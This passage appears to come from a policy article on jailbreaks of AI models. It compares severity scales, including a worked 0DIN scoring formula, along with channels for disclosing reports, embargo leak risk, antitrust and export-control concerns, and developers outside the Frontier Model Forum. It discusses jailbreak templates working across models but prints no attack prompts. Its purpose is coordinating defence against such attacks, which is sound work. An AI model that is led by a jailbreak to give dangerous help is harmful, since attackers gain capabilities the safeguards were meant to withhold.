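A jailbreak could score lower if other models share the weakness, because both scales compare the jailbroken model with what attackers can already use. That baseline changes over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw in 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have been severe, but the same behaviour today scores zero because every scanner can detect the flaw.

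This is sensible for measuring what one more jailbreak adds. But if the invented prompt works equally well on all four companies' models, and each company counts the other three models as existing tools, each could report little capability gain even though nobody had fixed anything. Graders could avoid this by not counting capabilities available only through the same jailbreak as part of those existing tools.

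### Counting the developers affected

0DIN's scale does count companies. With the weights described earlier, its formula is

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*S* + 0.30*F*)

where *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of subjects on which the technique works, and *F* the average fidelity of the answers.

Suppose 0DIN tests the invented jailbreak on ten models from five vendors. It works on six models from four vendors, extends to two of three subjects, and has a fidelity of 90%. Its score is 10 × (0.20 + 0.09 + 0.20 + 0.27) = 7.6. If it worked on only two models from one vendor, the score would be 10 × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.27) = 5.5.

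The difference of about two points reflects the wider problem, but the formula has the opposite weakness to the other two scales. It doesn't account for whether the answers give attackers anything new, so a technique that makes many chatbots repeat freely available material could score higher than a dangerous jailbreak of one model. It would be simpler to publish the Forum's severity rating next to a count of affected developers, without combining them.

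0DIN uses its scale to sort hundreds of bounty reports a month, so the scale has had more practical use than the first version of the Forum's. CNAS proposes other severity measures, including whether a jailbreak works in long conversations and autonomous tasks. Its severity score doesn't count how many developers are affected either, but CNAS wants the government to test each jailbreak on models across the industry.

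Experience in software security suggests that relying on any single score is risky. Resilient Cyber points out that the US government recently stopped using CVSS, the standard severity score, as the main basis for deciding how quickly its agencies must repair flaws. The score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an attacker could reach through it. Similarly, the same jailbreak is less dangerous in a customer-service chatbot than in an AI agent that can change a company's computer systems.

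Resilient Cyber's author also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades. The author helped found a rival scoring project and isn't neutral, but the concern is reasonable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and publishing how often a company's leadership overrules that expert.

### Who would pass reports on?

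Four existing or proposed arrangements could help get a report to the other affected developers, which a severity score doesn't do, but each leaves out someone important.

The Forum's agreement already covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which include the developers of many of the most capable models. It is voluntary and private, and members can share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities without publishing sensitive details. But SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI aren't members, and because the agreement is between companies, outside researchers can't submit reports directly. The public also can't tell how much the members share, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on this.

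In July 2026, a coalition from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released an open-source tool called FLARE-AI, which outside researchers can use to report AI flaws. It sends reports into CERT/CC's existing coordination process, so it doesn't require a new institution, and researchers don't need contacts at every company. But the project is at an early stage, and developers can choose not to respond.

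The US executive order of 2 June provides for a clearinghouse run by several government agencies. Anthropic has promised to take part and calls it a "cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse", which suggests it mainly concerns software flaws. It could receive vulnerabilities that a jailbroken model finds without passing the jailbreak itself on to other AI developers. Jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological or chemical weapons seem even further from its purpose.

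Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks of every kind. It would accept reports all year, check who submitted them, and use outside specialists to verify dangerous answers. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under one embargo. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from money the developers contributed, and release figures on how long it took to repair each model.

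Notifying developers simultaneously would most directly solve the problem of the second developer. The clearinghouse could also share training data for classifiers so that several companies could respond to one report, as in *Rapid Response*. Developers would still have to fund the clearinghouse and rewrite their confidentiality agreements, and there is no sign that most are ready to do so.

Meserole prefers to strengthen existing channels, because building on established trust is faster than creating an institution. That makes sense for reports that begin inside a member company, but it doesn't help an independent researcher who has found a jailbreak and knows nobody at those companies. The two approaches could complement each other if a clearinghouse took in outside reports and passed them to members through the Forum's channel.

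### Leaks and competition law

Sharing a working jailbreak with more people makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

where *n* is the number of organisations. That is about 5% for five organisations and 26% for 30. A clearinghouse holding unrepaired jailbreaks for every major model would also be an attractive target for spies and criminals.

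The best way to limit this risk is to keep *n* small. The clearinghouse could test a prompt on many models itself and send it only to developers whose models fail. The other developers could receive a general warning, or nothing until the embargo ends. A government that receives reports needs similar limits. Meserole asks for clear rules on when the public could obtain information that companies give to agencies voluntarily.

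A leak also has to be compared with current practice, in which some researchers post jailbreaks on social media because the alternative is staying silent permanently. A trusted channel with a fixed deadline might persuade some of them to wait, though nobody has measured how many would.

Competition law is another concern, because companies that coordinate their products can break it. Meserole asks the American government to explain what security information developers may exchange under existing antitrust and export-control law. Sharing a report of one attack and its fix seems much easier to defend than agreeing on what every model should refuse or when companies may release new ones. An independent clearinghouse could keep the exchange narrow by passing reports to each company separately.

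Export controls could be a harder obstacle to disclosure when an affected developer is in another country. A detailed jailbreak report may describe what a restricted model can do, so an American company might hesitate to send it to a Chinese competitor. Clear legal guidance would matter most in these cases, because foreign developers are also the least likely to hear about the problem through the Forum.

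### False confidence and missing developers

Figures on repaired jailbreaks could make models look safer than they are. A developer could have an excellent record of repairing reported jailbreaks while its models remain easy to attack in ways nobody has reported. Grok 4.5 similarly resisted one template but not FAR.AI's attacks.

Training on the same reports could also leave every developer with the same blind spots. The clearinghouse could keep some variants of each reported jailbreak private and test every fix on them. Publishing the percentage of these variants that still worked would be more informative than marking the report "fixed".

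Developers outside the arrangement are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a jailbreak works on five equally capable models, each from a different developer. Each developer needs 10 days to block the jailbreak after learning about it, and a developer that isn't told takes 100 days to discover it. If the researcher tells all five at once, attackers can use the jailbreak for only 10 days. If even one developer isn't told, attackers can use it on that developer's model for 110 days. Telling four developers instead of one leaves attackers fewer models to choose from after the first 10 days, but they still have at least one for the full 110.

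The calculation is pessimistic because models aren't equally capable. If only the leading models can help with a dangerous task, disclosing a jailbreak to their developers may be enough. But the nine models most vulnerable to the template included some from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are outside the Forum.

Chinese developers wouldn't have to accept American rules to receive a report, and they may want to repair their models for their own reasons. Techzine doubts that such rules could bind them anyway. Recent models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai resisted the template much better than DeepSeek's did, so Chinese developers don't all treat safeguards alike.

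A developer willing to fix a jailbreak in an open-weight model can protect only its own service and its next release. CNAS suggests that governments also respond to serious jailbreaks by protecting whatever is at risk, such as by helping likely targets secure their computers. A report about a model that nobody can repair still helps with this, because it shows what attackers can now do and who needs to prepare.
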